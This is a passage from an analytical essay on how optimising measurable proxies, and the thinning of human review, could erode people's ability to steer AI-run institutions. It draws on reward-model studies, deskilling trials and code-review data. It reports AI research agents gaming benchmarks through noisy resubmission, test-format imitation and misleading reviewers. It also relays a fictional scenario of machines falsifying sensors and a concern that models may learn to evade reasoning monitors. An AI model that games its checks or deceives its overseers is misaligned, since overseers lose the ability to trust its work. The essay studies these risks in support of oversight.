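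These results are encouraging because they require only a ranking that is right for now, not a complete formula for what people want. But the ranking has to compare ad revenue with community well-being, which the designers left out of the proxy because it was so hard to measure. In the model, the human can see well-being directly, but in practice people need a separate source of information about G, which more frequent updates don't provide.

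### Several measures, hidden tests and audits

One way to get more information is to use several measures at once. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this and several other remedies. They had AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in smaller language models, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear. For each behaviour, the agents tried to improve the model's results on three to five public tests.

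For each test, they calculated the share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that a method had closed. They then combined these shares using the geometric mean, which multiplies them together before taking a root. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two tests and none on a third has an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero. A method that closes 50% on all three scores 50% either way. So the agents couldn't make up for neglecting one test by doing very well on the others.

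When the agents optimised only one test, the improvement didn't carry over to new situations. When they used several tests, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model for all ten kinds of behaviour on a test the agents had never seen. This is good evidence for using several measures, at least when people already know what they are trying to fix.

The benefit of using several measures depends on their failing in different ways. Suppose each of three tests misses 20% of harmful changes. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss the same change less than 1% of the time. If their mistakes overlap, it could be as much as 20%. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, warn about this in AI safety research, where ten reassuring papers may all rest on one unproven assumption. Engineers face a similar problem when they combine several reward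 models by taking the average or lowest score. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that such combinations help, but reward models trained on the same judgements can inherit the same mistakes.

Hidden measures are harder to game, but they become less reliable as people use them to make choices. For each kind of behaviour, Chen and colleagues kept one test hidden from the agents. They then used these tests to choose which of the leading methods to examine further, so a method might have been chosen partly because of luck on the hidden test. They therefore treated a separate audit as the real test. A city would have the same problem if it kept a reading test secret and renewed publishers' contracts based on the results. Even if the publishers never saw a question, the city would still be selecting for high scores on that test.

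Replacing a measure regularly avoids some of this. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied what happens when engineers repeatedly collect new judgements of a model's latest answers, train a new reward model on them and optimise again. The experiments used a language model with 410 million parameters and a gold reward model with 7 billion. Overoptimisation shrank with each round, but for most methods the gains levelled off after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four. Keeping all the old judgements worked much better than using only the newest ones or a sample of fixed size, so it would be a mistake to discard the old test when introducing a new one.

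The model's starting point in each round also mattered. Restarting from the original model was reliable but limited how far optimisation could go. When Wolf and colleagues carried over what the model had learned in earlier rounds, the model often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. A better proxy therefore doesn't automatically undo what people or machines learned under the old one. For example, a school that has spent five years hiring people who are good at test preparation will still employ them after the test changes.

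Gao and colleagues had expected some of this. Under their formula for repeated updates, a fourth round adds less than half as much as a second, and updates do not reduce regressional failure.

Independent audits check for problems that routine measures miss. Chen and colleagues put the trained models through simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and the best methods did better than no training in almost every comparison. They also had an AI monitor check the agents' work for cheating, and it found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in case noise produced a higher score, a deliberate use of regressional failure. In ten, it had built training data that imitated a test's format, and in eight it had tried to mislead the reviewer (some attempts did more than one of these). Only one of the 39, a lucky resubmission,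 reached the top three for its task.

This is fairly reassuring, but the 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor caught. Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the researchers, did the final review of suspected cases, so it may well have had the same blind spots. Chen and colleagues point out that their agents weren't trying very hard to evade detection, and that agents that tried harder could tamper with the scoring.

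People can also stop optimising early, for instance by setting a KL budget. This leaves more time to repair the proxy, though it doesn't itself repair it. The timing needn't be exact. In the platform example, stopping at any proxy score between 2 and 14 leaves utility at least as high as it was at the start. But investors can see the 4 points of revenue and engagement that a platform gives up by stopping at 10, but not the diversity and well-being it gets in exchange.

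### When repair itself becomes trial and error

All these remedies need somebody to think of a better measure. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano expects people to eventually hand this job over to automated trial and error, which itself needs a measurable target.

He describes how this might happen in a later piece of fiction, *Another (outer) alignment failure story*. At first the failures are easy to understand. An automated financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme because the account balance looks good. A factory colludes with its auditors to report earnings that don't exist. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city while making the messages from it look fine. People fix each of these sensibly. They penalise advisers for fraud that is discovered later, correct the audits and punish the factory, and watch the city by satellite as well. Then they audit the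 auditors and add more cameras.

Each repair works but enlarges the system of checks. Eventually machines design and build most of the sensors, and people can no longer follow how the checks work. Automated watchdogs still give warnings, but people can't tell which are real. If they train a system to be sceptical, it always reports a problem that it can't demonstrate in terms they understand. In the end the machines disable the sensors or feed them false inputs, and the reports still look perfect.

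The important step comes well before this ending. Suppose a company trains a system to reduce the number of audits that are later found to be wrong. The system could do this by making the audits more accurate or by making mistakes less likely to be discovered. The company can add a measure of how often mistakes are discovered, but then it needs a way to check that measure too. Automated trial and error can improve performance on any measure the company already has. But in the story, people get better sensors only by recognising good new ideas about what to look at, and they do this much too slowly.

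People could automate the repair of proxies as well, by trying many measures and keeping the ones that work best, but someone would still have to judge what "best" means, and for this they need at least a few cases where they know the true answer. Christiano expects people to lose some of this knowledge for another reason. In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he says that people who deploy an AI system today often have to understand it quite well, but that the work of understanding a field and applying AI to it is likely to be automated.

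Christiano doesn't present the story as his forecast. He says that in it alignment is harder, society is more competent and the outcome is worse than he expects. The story also leaves out the enormous amount of safety work that people would be doing with AI's help, and he thinks a lot depends on that work.

Chen and colleagues' agents are a small working example of automated repair. They automated part of the diagnosis and nearly all the work of trying out changes, but people had already noticed the ten problems and built the tests. Five agents worked in parallel on each problem for up to 48 hours. On the seven problems for which experienced researchers had submitted ideas, the agents overtook the best of those ideas after about six hours on average. This comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the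 best of about 150 noisy scores. Chen and colleagues say that the agents would have nothing to aim at if a problem were so new or rare that nobody had a test for it.

### Whether AI could help people keep up

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied to Christiano's original post that even this slow kind of failure would probably be solved by default. He said Christiano's argument seems to assume that human reasoning stays as powerful as it is now, while people could use increasingly capable AI to improve it. Better reasoning would help with every part of the repair loop, including noticing that a proxy needs repair.

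This is plausible, but such tools need training too. Christiano's post lists reducing someone's feeling of uncertainty as easy to measure and increasing their knowledge as hard. An AI adviser trained on whether people feel better informed might give them confidence instead of knowledge. Shah's reply therefore works best for subjects where people later find out whether they were right.

Carl Shulman, another researcher, argued that the middle of Christiano's story is unstable, so he didn't expect a long period in which things quietly get worse. If people had fairly well-aligned AI, they would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and to undo harms such as manipulation by platforms that maximise clicks. If they no longer had the power to do that, they would lose control almost completely.

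Chen and colleagues ran an early experiment close to what Shulman had in mind. They had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data to improve an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on the simulated-conversation audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full training. This suggests that a weaker system can do useful repair work on a stronger one. But the 65% is weaker evidence than the results of the main experiments, because Sonnet 5 was optimising for the audit here, while in those experiments the audit was an independent check.

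The reply to Shulman in the same discussion was that a partly aligned system might aim at the wrong thing when asked to solve alignment. His plan would most plausibly work if the system proposed solutions that people could check. But if people could check them, supervising AI would have been fairly easy anyway.

The first half of this seems right, but the second half goes too far. Checking a solution is often much easier than finding one. Few people would have come up with the agents' best training methods, but anyone could run the hidden test. AI could help a great deal with problems like that. It would help less with a school curriculum whose effects take ten years to appear, because an AI's proposed repair would also take ten years to check.

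Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute explain why people might approve bad repairs even if no AI system were trying to sabotage them. They focus on tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people systematically misjudge. If developers train AI on human approval of such work, the mistakes that survive will tend to be the ones reviewers don't catch. Some will also be mistakes that no person would make. For example, an AI agent might name the file for a test of deceptive behaviour "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model that it is being tested. If agents also begin to design the metrics, a flaw in one metric will affect all the later work that relies on it.

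Their worry is greatest where one overconfident assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous system, since people might not get a second chance. A second chance is more likely with slow institutional drift. A city that approves a bad reading test can replace it, and people will eventually discover many mistakes of this kind. The danger is that the evidence arrives so late, or is so ambiguous, that people approve several more repairs before learning that the first one failed.

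Researchers hope to make hard judgements easier by breaking them into smaller ones. For example, two AI systems might debate a question so that a person only has to judge the point that decides the disagreement. Bowkis and colleagues think this can help if each part is easier to judge than the whole. But some parts will still need expert judgement, and existing methods don't combine the answers well when their uncertainties are linked.

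They propose ways to measure how much checking improves with AI help. Researchers could give non-experts problems that only experts can judge reliably, and see whether AI help brings their verdicts closer to the experts'. They could also have one team hide errors in a body of research and another look for them with AI help. If the assisted reviewers became more confident but no more accurate, that would be strong evidence against Shah's reply.

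## Evidence that human understanding is falling behind

Christiano's third step is that people no longer understand the systems they depend on well enough to repair them. This could happen in several ways. People might lose skills, or never learn them, because a machine does the work. An organisation might produce more than its staff can check, even if they are as skilled as ever. Or the systems might become impossible to understand, even for a skilled person with plenty of time. The remedy depends on the cause. Training would help doctors who are out of practice, but not good engineers who have no time to read their company's code.

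### Operators who only watch

The classic argument about skills comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which looked at industrial plants where a computer runs the process and a human operator takes over when something goes wrong.

Manual control skills fade without practice, so an expert who has spent years watching a computer run a process may handle the controls like a beginner. An experienced operator can bring the output smoothly to its target with a few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, making the output swing back and forth. The operator usually has to take over when something unusual is happening, which requires more skill than normal running does.

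Knowledge fades in a similar way. People remember what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge mentions a concern that automated plants were relying on people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack that experience. If so, automation could work well for a generation of staff before anyone noticed that this knowledge had been lost.

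Watching an automated system is also difficult, because even highly motivated people can keep their attention on a display where little happens for only about half an hour. Making them keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If managers installed the computer because it makes better decisions than a person, the operator has no good basis for overruling it. Bainbridge concludes that an operator can only judge whether the computer's decisions seem acceptable. Most people would have to supervise an automated institution in the same way, and they would catch bad decisions only if those decisions looked bad. Automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it, so nobody sees the trend until the system can no longer compensate.

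Bainbridge suggests letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Neither prepares them for a fault that nobody has thought of, though they can practise general strategies. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice.

This argument comes from industrial experience and doesn't include an estimate of how quickly people lose skills or how much they lose. Researchers have recently tried to measure these effects for AI.

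### Doctors who get used to AI

Many doctors who examine the bowel with a camera now use software that marks possible growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) asked whether doctors who get used to this software become worse at finding growths without it. They used records from four Polish centres to compare examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. Nineteen experienced doctors performed 795 of these examinations before and 648 after.

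*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, reports that the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. That would mean about 60 fewer patients with an adenoma found per 1,000 examinations. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The doctors may have lost some skill or stopped looking as hard. But nobody assigned patients at random, so the mix of patients may have changed. If, once the software was available, doctors used it mainly for the patients they were most worried about, the patients they examined without it would have had fewer adenomas to find. Seasonal differences or a longer trend could also explain some of the drop. The review found no other direct evidence of this kind of skill loss.

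A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured how often the doctors found at least one growth of 5 mm or more:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
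| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse after using AI than before.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some of their patients, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary and disappear some time after doctors stop using the software. If so, doctors could recover during a year-long software outage, but an afternoon would probably be too short.

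The Norwegian result is also compatible with a real loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.76 to 1.12. At the lower end, their detection rate would have fallen from 28% to roughly 23%, which is nearly as large as the Polish drop. The software did not improve their results while they had it, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose skill. The inexperienced doctors had more than a year of extra practice between the first phase and the last, which could have hidden a loss. Three of them performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

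Other studies are more encouraging but have similar weaknesses. Okumura and colleagues found that doctors' detection rates without AI held up over three years, and an accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this a reassuring signal. However, Pedersen and colleagues point out that the doctors may just have improved with time. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors trained with AI later did better than those trained without it, but it compared only six doctors. A lasting loss of skill among experienced doctors is therefore possible, but nobody has shown that it happens.

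### Learning with AI's help

The evidence is stronger for people who are still learning, because researchers can randomly assign who gets AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, did this with 52 software developers. Most were junior engineers who had used the programming language Python every week for at least a year, according to InfoQ (2026). None of them knew Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They completed two coding tasks with Trio, some with an AI assistant and some without, and then took a quiz.

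Developers who had used AI scored 17% lower than those who hadn't. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) gives the difference as 0.74 standard deviations. If the scores were normally distributed, about 77% of the developers without AI scored higher than the average developer with it. The AI users also weren't significantly faster on average, so they didn't save time in exchange for learning less.

How developers used AI seemed to matter. Those who asked it conceptual questions scored 65% or higher on the quiz, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. But Shen and Tamkin didn't assign anyone to a way of using AI, so better learners may simply have been more likely to ask questions. The experiment also covered only one library, Trio, and a short period of learning. It doesn't show whether the AI users would have caught up after a month of working with Trio, or whether developers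 lose skills they already have.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in 2025) reports a similar result from a much larger experiment. Nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classrooms at a Turkish high school had four 90-minute mathematics sessions, which PsyPost says covered about 15% of the semester's curriculum. Some students practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a modified version called GPT Tutor, and the rest with only their textbooks and notes.

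*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better during practice than students with no AI, but 17% worse in the exam, which they took without help. Practice scores (M) are a good proxy for what students can do by themselves (G) as long as the students solve the problems. Once a chatbot can solve them, the scores can rise while the students learn less. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have wanted to give every class the chatbot.

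GPT Tutor largely avoided the harm. According to Knowledge at Wharton, it used input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. So the damage came from the way the chatbot helped, which the designers could change without building a new model. Students didn't necessarily learn more with GPT Tutor than they would have with a textbook. And an experiment with four sessions and a chatbot from 2023 can't show what happens to students who use AI throughout their schooling.

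*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, found that people's performance with AI overstated how well they would later do alone. Without AI, people who had previously asked for its help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had never asked. But people chose whether to ask, so those who found the puzzles harder may have asked more often.

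AI can also teach well. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a trial in which 968 people practised communicating with empathy while an AI assessed and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures, which is a large effect. In this trial people did the work and the AI commented on it, whereas the ordinary chatbot in Turkey could do the work for its users. People may learn more when they do the thinking themselves, but the trials don't establish this because, as the paper cautions, they randomised the tools people used and not how much thinking they did.

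None of this shows that a society is losing the ability to repair its proxies. Many lost skills don't matter. Few people mind being worse at long division than their grandparents, for example. The skills that matter here are the ones people need to notice a machine's mistakes. Shen and Tamkin came closest to testing these. The AI users in their study were worse at reading code and finding bugs in it, and a junior engineer who can't do either is poorly placed to supervise an AI that writes code.

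### More code than anyone reads

An organisation can fall behind even if everyone in it keeps their skills. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity within a year by using AI. The company measured productivity by the number of *pull requests* each engineer got merged every month. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues usually review before merging it into the shared code.

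*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at one company and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. Other changes at the company accounted for some of this increase. The paper compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues in the same months, and cautiously estimated that AI had multiplied output by 1.46. Two other methods gave smaller effects, one of which wasn't statistically significant.

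Reviewers couldn't keep up. The company's total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of people reviewing them grew only to 1.5 times. The company turned to AI reviewers:

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

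Suppose a company started with 100 pull requests a month and followed these figures. At first, 11 would get no human review. Later, 99 out of 310 would get none. The number with a written human comment would also grow, from 39 to 65. People were reviewing more than before, and they fell behind only because the number of pull requests grew faster.

He and colleagues looked for signs that the developers were gaming the target, as some of Amazon's staff did with KiroRank, and found few. If developers had split their work into small pieces, the typical pull request would have shrunk, but its median size rose from 35 lines to 61. New features and bug fixes also grew faster than routine maintenance. He and colleagues caution that none of this shows how valuable the extra code was. What happened at the company looks more like the incomplete proxies in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. The target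 left out careful review, which became scarcer as the number everyone was watching went up.

This company is unusual because it had no limits on its spending on AI tools and had many new code repositories, where the gains were largest. Open-source software, whose code anyone can inspect, provides broader evidence. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined AI projects from 224 organisations and compared early 2024 with the nine months to June 2026.

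They found that the typical regular contributor was submitting 183% more code. People still reviewed about 80% of changes without detectable AI use, the same share as before. But the number of comments human reviewers wrote per thousand lines fell to 46% of its early-2024 level for these changes, and to 36% for changes where an AI had left traces. If the 183% increase and the fall to 46% both applied to someone who used to submit 1,000 lines and get ten comments, that person would now submit 2,830 lines and get 13 comments.

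Fewer comments per line could mean that reviewers are paying less attention. It could also mean that AI tools catch many small mistakes before a person looks, or that AI-written code is longer for the same amount of substance. Bodkin and colleagues call the decline suggestive of reduced attention, which seems about right. In their data, the gap in review is clearest for accounts that use automation to submit hundreds of changes a quarter. People reviewed about half of these changes in early 2024, but less than 30% later. In projects that had been active throughout, the share fell less, to around 40%.

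Other evidence suggests that projects don't simply accept whatever an AI produces. At the company that He and colleagues studied, changes labelled as AI-written got about 9% more human comments than others by the same author in the same month, after allowing for size, and took about 20% longer from first review to merging. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) compared five coding agents with people and found that changes from four of the agents got more comments on average than human ones. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that changes from bots were less likely to succeed. Bot changes that GitHub's Copilot had reviewed had a 21.5% lower chance of being merged at any given moment than changes it had not reviewed.

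But *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes people made with AI in open-source projects were closed without any explicit review. Review practice evidently varies a lot. When they have time, reviewers seem willing to examine AI-written code, and often do so more carefully than they examine human code.

### Inside the AI companies

Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. Bodkin and colleagues cite this figure along with similar claims by OpenAI and Google. The figure doesn't measure how closely engineers read the code, because it would be the same whether they read every line or none.

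Programmers can sometimes safely leave code unread. They have long used compilers to translate their programs into machine instructions, which they rarely read. A compiler follows fixed rules, so a programmer who understands the original program knows what the translation will do. An AI, by contrast, has to interpret a request such as "make the login page faster", and it might do that by removing a security check. Someone has to read the AI's code, or test it in a way that would reveal the missing check.

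Reading all the code soon becomes impractical. One engineer supervised Sumner's port of 535,496 lines of code (porting means rewriting a program to run in a different language or environment). At 300 lines an hour, one person would need about 45 weeks full-time to read it. The engineer can rely on tests instead. In a port, the old program provides a good check because the new one should behave the same way, but most new software has no earlier program to compare it with.

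Some AI company employees say they have largely stopped reading code. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more and that researchers are coming to depend on models "even to perceive the world". An OpenAI researcher who posts as roon said that staff now have to ask one copy of Astra, the company's flagship model, to read what another has produced, and that people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. An Anthropic employee described realising, on days when everything breaks, that "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

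Bodkin and colleagues collected these remarks to support their proposal, and people who still read all their code have less reason to post about it. Still, the remarks show that some well-informed people think they understand less of their own work than they used to. Asking a second copy of the model to explain the first one's code may help, but the second copy may well miss the same things.

### What a flat revert rate proves

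If people are reviewing less carefully, more bad code should get through, but this didn't obviously happen at the company He and colleagues studied. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell gradually from 91% to 85%. The share that were *reverts*, which undo an earlier change, stayed flat or fell slightly. Developers were also not especially likely to open a bug fix in the weeks after an AI-written change.

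The merge rate is weak evidence about quality, because a pull request that an automatic reviewer approved with little scrutiny counts the same as one that an expert studied for an hour. Reverts are better evidence, since they depend on what happens once the code is in use. But a revert happens only if somebody notices a problem, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo the change instead of patching it.

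Suppose a company makes 1,000 changes to its code, and 20 of them contain a serious defect. People notice half of the defects and revert those changes, so the revert rate is 1%. The company then doubles its output and reviews it less carefully, and 80 of the 2,000 changes contain a serious defect. People now understand the code less well and notice only a quarter of the defects. They revert 20 changes, so the revert rate is still 1%, but the number of undetected defects has risen from 10 to 60. The revert rate works as a proxy for quality only as long as people keep noticing the same share of defects.

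Nobody knows whether anything like this happened at the company. He and his colleagues say their measures miss maintainability and many defects and incidents, and they reasonably interpret the results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. A change that crashed the product would probably have been reverted within days, but not one that made the code a little harder to modify or opened a security hole that nobody had exploited yet.

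The flat rates also count against predictions of disaster. By the end, AI was writing about 90% of the company's pull requests. If AI-written code needed close human reading to be any good, some sign of trouble should have appeared by now. Perhaps the automated reviewers are good enough, or perhaps much of the human reviewing was never very useful.

### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, it is possible to check work without understanding it. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not made public. A specialist who spent a week checking each one would need about 14 years to finish.

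However, many of the manuscripts came with proofs in Lean, a language in which mathematicians can write a theorem and its proof precisely enough for a computer to check every step. The checking program is fairly small and works the same way whether a person or an AI wrote the proof. If every step follows from the ones before it, the theorem is true, so a mathematician can rely on it without knowing why it holds.

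People still have to read the theorem itself. Suppose a model produces a proof of a seemingly important result about a certain kind of number, but defines that kind of number so that none exist. Any statement about all such numbers is then true, because there is no number that could make it false, and Lean would accept the proof. Lean checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement, so a person has to check that the statement means what everyone thinks it means. This is usually much less work than checking the proof, which may run to hundreds of pages while the statement and its definitions take up only a few.

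A result can be correct even if nobody understands it. This may not do much harm in mathematics, because a proved theorem stays true and nobody has to repair it. But mathematicians also want proofs to explain things, since the idea in one proof often helps them with another problem, and a correct proof that nobody understands is much less useful for that.

The method works because mathematicians can write down exactly what they want to prove. Engineers can sometimes do the same for software, for instance when they want to prove that a program never sends a payment twice. But a city can't write down in Lean what it means for children to understand a book. When people can specify the goal exactly, machines can do more and more of the work without anyone having to follow it. People still have to look at the results and think about them when they can't specify the goal exactly, which is also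 when their proxies are most likely to be wrong.

### Reasoning that is harder to read

Even with enough time and skill, people may be unable to follow what an AI system is doing. Nobody can predict a large model's behaviour by inspecting the billions of numbers inside it. But this has always been true of large models, so it doesn't show that understanding is getting worse.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer or act, which has been very useful to the people who supervise them. Without it, the investigators of the Hugging Face attack could not have known that the agents recognised the attack as unethical.

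In September 2026 OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become harder to monitor. The statement deserves weight because a company has little to gain from saying this about its own product. But it is one company's assessment of one model, and reasoning that is harder to monitor may still reveal a lot.

One plausible reason this might continue is that rewarding a model only for correct answers does nothing to favour reasoning that people can follow, so the model may drift towards a private shorthand. Engineers could penalise suspicious sentences in the reasoning, but the model might then learn to avoid detection, which is what METR worried about.

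A better option may be to accept some loss of performance in exchange for reasoning that people can read. Bainbridge recommended something like this in 1983. If an operator has to monitor a computer's decisions in detail, she argued, the computer should make them by methods and at a speed that the operator can follow, even if this is technically less efficient. An AI company that did this would have a slower or less capable model than it could have built, and perhaps a less capable one than a competitor's.

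The evidence that people lack time to review what AI systems do is currently much stronger than the evidence that the systems have become impossible to understand. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human oversight long before the output becomes too difficult for experts to understand. If they are right, a company could still understand most of what its systems do by producing less or hiring more reviewers, though both are expensive.

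### How often people still step in

People are still closely involved in a lot of AI research. According to figures OpenAI published in September 2026, more than half of the successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed a person to intervene, so AI research does not yet appear to be fully automated. An engineer who has to intervene partway through a task will probably learn something about what the agent was doing.

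But an engineer can intervene without understanding much. If a program crashes, the engineer can keep pasting the error message into the chat and asking the agent to try again until the program runs. Each request counts as an intervention, but the engineer may end up knowing no more about the code than before. Bodkin and colleagues make this point about the intervention rates that the companies publish. A fall in these rates would also be ambiguous, because agents may have improved or people may no longer notice when something is wrong.

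Bodkin and colleagues propose measuring understanding directly through a *comprehension audit*. Independent experts would pick a piece of research or engineering work and ask the team responsible to explain, without help from AI, how it was designed, what the code does and why they made the choices they did. No single person would have to know everything, and the team wouldn't have to explain why a model behaves as it does, since nobody in the field can do that reliably. If the team failed, the company would have to hold back anything that depended on the work until somebody understood it.

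A company wouldn't need many audits to discover that a team couldn't explain much of its work. If the team couldn't explain a quarter of it, 17 randomly chosen audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If it couldn't explain 5%, the company would need 90 audits for the same chance. People might cram for an audit, so Bodkin and colleagues want to give them little notice and ask what they knew when they approved the work.

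No AI company has tried this yet. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot would take about three months and involve 22 audits, 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's time.

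## How separate proxy failures could add up to a society people no longer steer

A company whose engineers no longer read its code has a problem, but its customers can leave and its competitors can do better. The fourth step in Christiano's route, in which institutions drift away from human purposes, requires many such problems to occur together and something to stop people from fixing them one at a time. Part I of *What failure looks like* describes how he thinks this could happen.

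### Part I as an argument

Christiano tells it as a story. As an argument, it runs roughly like this:

1. Trial and error is a powerful way to reach goals that people can measure cheaply and soon, and a poor way to reach other goals.
2. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, but does much less for the human reasoning that the other goals depend on.
3. People therefore build measurable proxies for what they want, and hand more and more decisions to systems that optimise them.
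4. Under enough optimisation, the proxies come apart from the goals.
5. People repair the proxies for a while, but eventually the job becomes too hard for human reasoning. They automate it too, and give it another measurable target.
6. By then people can't reverse course, because they don't agree that anything is wrong, anyone who slows down loses ground, and the systems themselves work against reform.

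If all six premises hold, measurable goals determine where society goes, and what people want for the future has less and less effect. The experiments on reward models support a limited version of the fourth premise, and the evidence about repair and understanding bears on the fifth. The rest of the argument is about how whole societies choose and compete, which nobody can test with a comparable experiment.

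### Why trial and error favours what people can measure

In Christiano's example of persuading Bob to vote for Alice, her campaign could send 50 different messages to people like Bob each morning and count by evening how many of them had promised to vote for her. That makes more than 18,000 tests a year. The campaign could also use the results to train a model that predicts how Bob will react, then search for the message with the best predicted reaction, without anyone needing to know why it works.

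Suppose instead that Bob's friend Carla wants to help him decide whether to vote for Alice. The results take years to arrive. If Alice's job has a four-year term, Bob gets five results in twenty years. Even then, he sees only what happened under Alice and not what would have happened under her opponent, and he still has to decide which he would have preferred. So Carla has to reason about what Alice's policies would do and what kind of society Bob wants. She can still use data, but she has to understand the subject to interpret it. If unemployment falls, for instance, she needs to work out whether Alice helped cause it.

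Machine learning could let the campaign test 50,000 messages a day instead of 50, but a term in office would still last four years. Christiano expects the same elsewhere. It is easier to raise someone's reported life satisfaction than to help them live a good life, and easier to increase their wealth on paper than their real control over resources.

AI may well help Carla too, so Bob's advice needn't get worse. If persuasion becomes 100 times as effective and honest advice twice as effective, Bob gets better advice than he does now, but persuasion becomes 50 times as effective relative to advice. Whether he ends up worse off depends on how well good advice protects him from persuasion, which the argument doesn't establish.

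In a comment on *What failure looks like*, Tobias Baumann asked why AI should make any of this worse, given that people and organisations already optimise for what is easy to measure. He saw the bias towards measurable goals as a limitation of current machine learning that a more general intelligence might not share. Christiano agreed that the bias wasn't a necessary feature of AI, but he was describing what he thought most likely to go wrong with technologies that essentially try a lot of things and do more of what works.

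Baumann's objection has become stronger since 2019. Language models can now follow a request such as "make this letter kinder", although nobody has written a formula for kindness. Jan Kulveit, another commenter, suggested that human values might be combinations of measurable goals and detailed models of the world, in which case good enough proxies could represent them. But engineers still choose between models partly by how people rate the answers, which can favour flattery, as an OpenAI update to ChatGPT showed. A model that predicts well over a day and over a month may also predict well over a year. Inferring what is good for people from what they approve of is a bigger leap, because on many important questions nobody has the right answers to train on.

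### Companies, investors, police and legislators

Christiano gives four examples of proxies that work at first and then stop working. The first is profit, a proxy for the value companies deliver to consumers. Suppose a mattress company can spend $1 million on better springs, which would bring in $2 million, or on misleading advertisements, which would bring in $1.5 million. It buys the springs. If AI makes the advertisements twice as effective and does little for springs, the company buys the advertisements, although its goal is still profit. Christiano expects that profit will eventually come mostly from extortion, theft, manipulating consumers, and getting regulators to serve the companies they are supposed to control.

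Christiano thinks the owners of these companies will sometimes try to object, or at least to spend their growing profits on something better. But an investor who pays an adviser to reduce malaria will probably judge the adviser by reports, and it is easier to improve the reports than to get mosquito nets to remote villages. Investors would own more every year on paper, but Christiano expects them to end up surrounded by advisers who manipulate them into believing they have had an impact.

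His third case is the police, who will reduce complaints and raise people's reported sense of security, eventually by hiding their failures, suppressing complaints and coercing citizens. Something similar has already happened without AI. *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (Clarke, 2020) describes CompStat, a system that many American police departments use to track crime and police activity, and that influences officers' pay and promotion. Cities became much safer at first, but officers also began to leave crimes out of the record or misreport them, and to target people of the same race and age as known offenders. In New York, reported crime was at one point down by 80%, while officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40%.

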